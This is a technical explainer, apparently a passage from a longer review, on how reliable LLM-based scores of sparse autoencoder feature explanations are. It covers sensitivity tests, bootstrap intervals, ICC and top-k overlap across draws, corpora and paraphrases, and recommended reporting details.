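These results depend on a language model's ratings. Puri and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o mini, which agreed with GPT-4o on about 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept and 79% of those that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing it. Mistakes in the first group can affect Purity a lot, because that group was about 12 times as large as the second.

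### When the feature itself is unreliable

If a text fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature, the explanation may be too broad, or the feature may respond to only an arbitrary part of the concept it seems to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these possibilities by testing the feature without an explanation. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate the feature and ask it for ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

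Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of the 2,061 features they analysed, 1,347 had a SAEBench-style score of at least 0.9, which requires at least 13 right answers out of 14. Yet 82 of these high-scoring features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 could have scored this low by chance. A feature that really activates on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

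The generated texts seem to resemble the real ones. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the feature's active texts, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

SAEBench's ten random windows would rarely contain such texts, so a feature with low sensitivity can get a high score. Rewording the explanation may not help. In feature absorption, for example, a feature for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature does. The explanation "mathematics" would then produce false alarms on algebra, and an accurate explanation would need to list the exceptions.

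In early experiments, adding an automated explanation to the 15 example texts made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think some explanations were too general or imprecise.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages exclude features with fewer than 15 active examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when Tian and colleagues shortened the texts. The exclusions removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the million-feature SAEs, so the results mostly describe common features that need little context.

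## Would the same explanation get the same score on another draw of texts?

A sparse feature may be active on only five of the 640 tokens in a scoring set of ten 64-token sequences. The correlation score then depends almost entirely on how many of those five tokens the explanation covers, so the same explanation can score very differently on another ten sequences.

### Why 640 tokens can amount to five observations

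The narrow "stop" explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", covers half of its feature's activations and has no false alarms. Suppose a researcher scores it on many top-and-random samples. Each has five top-activating sequences with one active token apiece, and five random sequences in which the feature is silent. Chance decides how many of the five active tokens the explanation catches:

| Active tokens caught | Share of samples | Score | Textbook 95% interval |
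|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | none | – |
| 1 | 16% | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.00 | – |

The textbook interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts the score *r* into *z*, adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the number of tokens *n*, and converts both ends back:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

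Over an unlimited number of such sequences, the explanation would score 0.71. A 95% interval should contain that value in 95% of samples, but here it never does. The formula treats the 640 tokens as independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution. Of these, 635 are silent tokens that the simulator also leaves silent. They increase *n*, which narrows the interval, but they provide no evidence about recall.

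Units that stay active through a whole text cause a different problem, because neighbouring tokens largely repeat one another. When statisticians estimate an average from such data, they replace *n* with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens per sequence and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same sequence. If ρ is 0.5, the 640 tokens give about as much information as 20 independent ones. A correlation score needs a more complicated correction, but the effective sample size can shrink by a similar amount.

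### Resampling whole sequences

The bootstrap gives a better interval by imitating new samples with redraws from the existing one. The researcher draws ten sequences from the original ten with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Every token keeps its real and simulated activation. The researcher computes the pooled correlation, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. In a top-and-random sample, the researcher must redraw the five top sequences and the five random ones separately to keep the mix the same in every resample.

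If the explanation caught three of the five active tokens, this interval runs from 0.45 to 1.00. That is wide, and it would still contain 0.71 if the explanation had caught one, two or four.

Redrawing single tokens would break up the sequences and treat neighbouring tokens as independent again. Researchers in other fields also keep related measurements together. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), a study of how people rate images, redraws whole scenes along with random halves of the raters 10,000 times.

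The bootstrap cannot reproduce errors that the sample does not contain. If the explanation caught all five active tokens, every resample would score 1.00 and the interval would have zero width. The same happens to the broad explanation, "the word *stop*", in the three out of four samples whose random texts contain no false alarm, although it scores 0.32 on the corpus.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

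*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben and colleagues (July 2026), measures how far scores move when researchers repeat the whole procedure. The study covers SAE features from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. It uses four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity score from *FADE*. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Aiming for about 250 features at a time, the researchers varied one factor and kept the others at their defaults:

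- the texts drawn for each feature (five draws of ten texts, each from the feature's 100 top-activating texts)
- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording (the original explanation and three paraphrases)

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

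The "between" variance measures how much features differ in their stable scores, and the "within" variance measures how much one feature's score moves when the conditions change. For example, if stable scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each new draw adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score. The researchers call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or higher good.

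These are the results, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

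Simulation scores hardly changed when the explanation was reworded and the texts stayed the same, but scores on a new draw of texts were almost unrelated to the old ones. (An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when features' average scores differ less than expected by chance.) Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look too stable, but the simulation ICC on Pythia was still 0.80 with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini.

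Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50, so the judge may have barely been able to do the task. In that case, all features would get nearly the same score, the variance between features would be tiny, and even small random changes would produce a low ICC. The low fuzzing ICCs therefore need not mean that the judge responded to wording instead of meaning, which is the explanation the researchers suggest.

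The researchers also scored three types of SAE under fixed conditions to compare these effects with the effect of SAE architecture. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7% according to the main text, but the figures in the appendix table are 50% and 2%. Either way, a researcher who scores two SAEs on one draw each can't safely attribute a modest difference to the SAEs. The percentages for all the sources add up to about 100 without any share for differences between individual features, so they measure the size of each source relative to the others, not its share of the total spread of scores.

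### A new draw also brought a new explanation

According to the appendix, Gemini Flash wrote a new explanation for each draw of texts, so both the explanation and the texts could change the score. The draw experiment therefore does not quite show whether the same explanation would get the same score on another draw.

The texts probably mattered more than the wording of the explanations. Explanations from different draws were nearly as similar as paraphrases, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on Pythia compared with 0.94 for paraphrases. One Pythia feature got the explanation "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of its five draws, at least as printed in the appendix, but the simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The researchers chose this feature as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often scores vary this much.

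The simulator was prompted for one number per text instead of one per token, which may also add noise. If the code followed the prompt, each score was computed from only as many values as there were texts. With 20 texts and a score of 0.70, even the standard 95% confidence interval would run from 0.37 to 0.87. With ten texts, scores for an explanation unrelated to the feature would have a standard deviation of 0.33. Much of the instability could then come from correlating so few numbers, and simulating each token might give steadier scores.

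Some features were also active in very few texts. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active somewhere in the Pile sample, only 143 were active in at least ten texts. For the others, a pool meant to hold 100 "top-activating" texts would have to be much smaller or include texts on which the feature was inactive or barely active.

### Whole draws scored high or low

Independent errors should mostly cancel out in an average over many features. The draw experiment covered 239 features on Pythia and 159 on Apertus, but the averages still varied widely:

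| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

Bad luck with individual features can't plausibly produce an average of −0.124, which is about eight standard errors below zero. The two models also have their best and worst averages in the same draws, although their features differ and activate on different texts. This suggests that something about each draw affected all features alike. The code may have used the same random seed for every feature, so that a given draw always took texts from the same positions in the ranked list. Chen found seeds that reset this way in other scoring software.

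The algebra feature also got its two highest scores on draws 1 and 2 and its lowest on draw 4, so part of the wide range in its scores comes from the draw rather than the feature.

The version of the ICC used for draws counts such shared shifts as instability. Removing them, in a calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, gives a simulation ICC of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still very poor, so the shifts are not the main reason for the low ICC. But they make it harder to treat the study as a measurement of ordinary sampling error.

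### How averages can stay steady while the top features change

Average scores varied much less across corpora and paraphrases than across draws. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.71 on the Pile, 0.67 on C4, 0.66 on Wikipedia and 0.57 on code. From these averages alone, the choice among the first three corpora might seem to matter little.

The researchers therefore also checked whether the ten highest-scoring features stayed the same. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. They then divided this index by the value expected from random selection to get the lift, so a lift of 1 means the overlap is at chance level. For simulation on Pythia, the lift was 0.68 across corpora and 0.82 across draws, so two top-ten lists shared less than one feature on average. Across paraphrases, the lift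 was 28, or about seven shared features out of ten.

The example with an ICC of 0.1 shows how both results can hold at once. A single score has an error of 0.3, but the average over 250 features has an error of only about 0.02 if the errors are independent. The ten highest scores, however, are mostly due to chance in that draw. A feature that scored 0.5 above the average is expected to score only 0.05 above it on the next draw. If someone picks the best-explained features for closer study, most of those features' apparent advantage will disappear on a new draw.

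A change of corpus can also legitimately alter scores, since a feature that responds to legal language will have little to respond to in computer code. But the overlap was also at chance level between the Pile and C4. Both are general collections of text, so specialised features are a less convincing explanation there.

Stable scores can also be misleading. One Apertus feature scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on all four corpora, even though its four explanations have almost nothing in common: headings and titles, descriptions of physical objects, the attribution of statements, and assembly language. Each explanation may fit the ten texts it came from and others like them, but it seems unlikely that all four are good accounts of the same feature.

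### Why Chen found much steadier scores

Chen measured reliability by splitting each feature's texts into two halves and scoring the same explanation on each half. If features that score well on one half also score well on the other, the scores are reliable for ranking features. Across 49 features, split-half reliability was 0.925 for the centred Neuronpedia snippets and 0.888 for the windows with the peak at a random position.

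A half contains less data than the whole, so its scores are noisier. The usual adjustment is the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of the full set from the correlation *r* between the halves:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula converts a split-half correlation of 0.60, for example, into a reliability of 0.75. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

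Reliability also limits how closely two sets of scores can agree. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) explains that noise multiplies the true correlation between two measurements by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Chen's snippet and window scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. Correcting for noise raises this to roughly 0.8, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

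The same data were much less reliable for choosing between explanations of one feature. Chen had 105 explanations for the 49 features, usually two per feature, and repeatedly split the texts in half to see which explanation scored best in each half. The best-scoring explanation differed between halves for 25% of features on the snippets and 31% on the windows. Random choices would differ about half the time. Chen concludes that ten windows per feature are too few to rank a feature's explanations.

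These results are compatible because scores differ far more between features than between explanations of the same feature. If each score has a standard error of 0.1 and true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across features, the reliability across features is 0.9. But if one explanation's true score is only 0.05 higher than another's, and their errors are independent, the worse explanation will score higher more than a third of the time. Scoring both explanations on the same texts cancels some of the error in the difference between their scores. A researcher can then resample the texts and compute that difference each time, instead of comparing a separate interval for each score.

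Several differences could explain why Chen's scores were so much steadier than those in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*:

| | Chen | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Fixed | New for each draw |
| Texts compared | Random halves of one set | Separate draws from the top 100 |
| Predictions | One per token | One per text, according to the prompt |
| Simulator | Jev | Gemini Flash |
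| Shared shifts between draws | Do not affect the correlation | Lower the ICC |

The number of predictions seems the most likely cause, since it would add a lot of noise to every score, but neither study varied it. Jev itself added little noise. When Chen reran it on identical inputs, its token predictions correlated with the first ones at 0.995 or higher.

A reliable score isn't necessarily valid. The centred snippets had the higher split-half reliability, even though a rule that ignores the explanation scores 0.72 on them. A feature with one sharp peak in the middle of every snippet will tend to score well on both halves, and part of that consistency may come from how the snippets were cut.

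### A check to run and details to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for anyone who wants to compare SAEs or select features. The researcher runs the pipeline several times, changing one factor, and computes the ICC and the lift. An ICC below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable, and a lift below 2 means the selection of top features is close to chance. They recommend varying the draw by default because it takes the fewest resources. Their five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. Comparing the wording of the explanations takes fewer resources, but it would have missed the problem with the algebra feature.

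The check would be more informative with two series of draws, one that keeps the explanation fixed and one that generates a new explanation for each draw. The first would measure the effect of the scored texts alone, and any additional instability in the second would come from the explainer.

If a pipeline fails, averaging the scores from several draws can help. With *K* draws and an ICC of ρ for one draw, the reliability of the average is

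$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.12, five draws give a reliability of 0.41, and reaching 0.75 takes 22. Scoring more texts per draw might be simpler.

The researchers also list the minimum that a paper should report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | Number of activating texts and how they were selected |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
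| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | ICC, top-*k* lift or both |

The list leaves out the scoring model, which the researchers did not vary. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, offers some evidence about its effect. The paper scored each feature on 15 unseen texts, and scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. This suggests that the choice between those two judges matters little, but it doesn't test whether either would give the same scores on another 15 texts.

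The list also omits the number and source of the silent texts, the length of each text, and whether the simulator predicts a value for every token or one for the whole text. Without those details, another researcher could follow every item on the list and still compute a different score.
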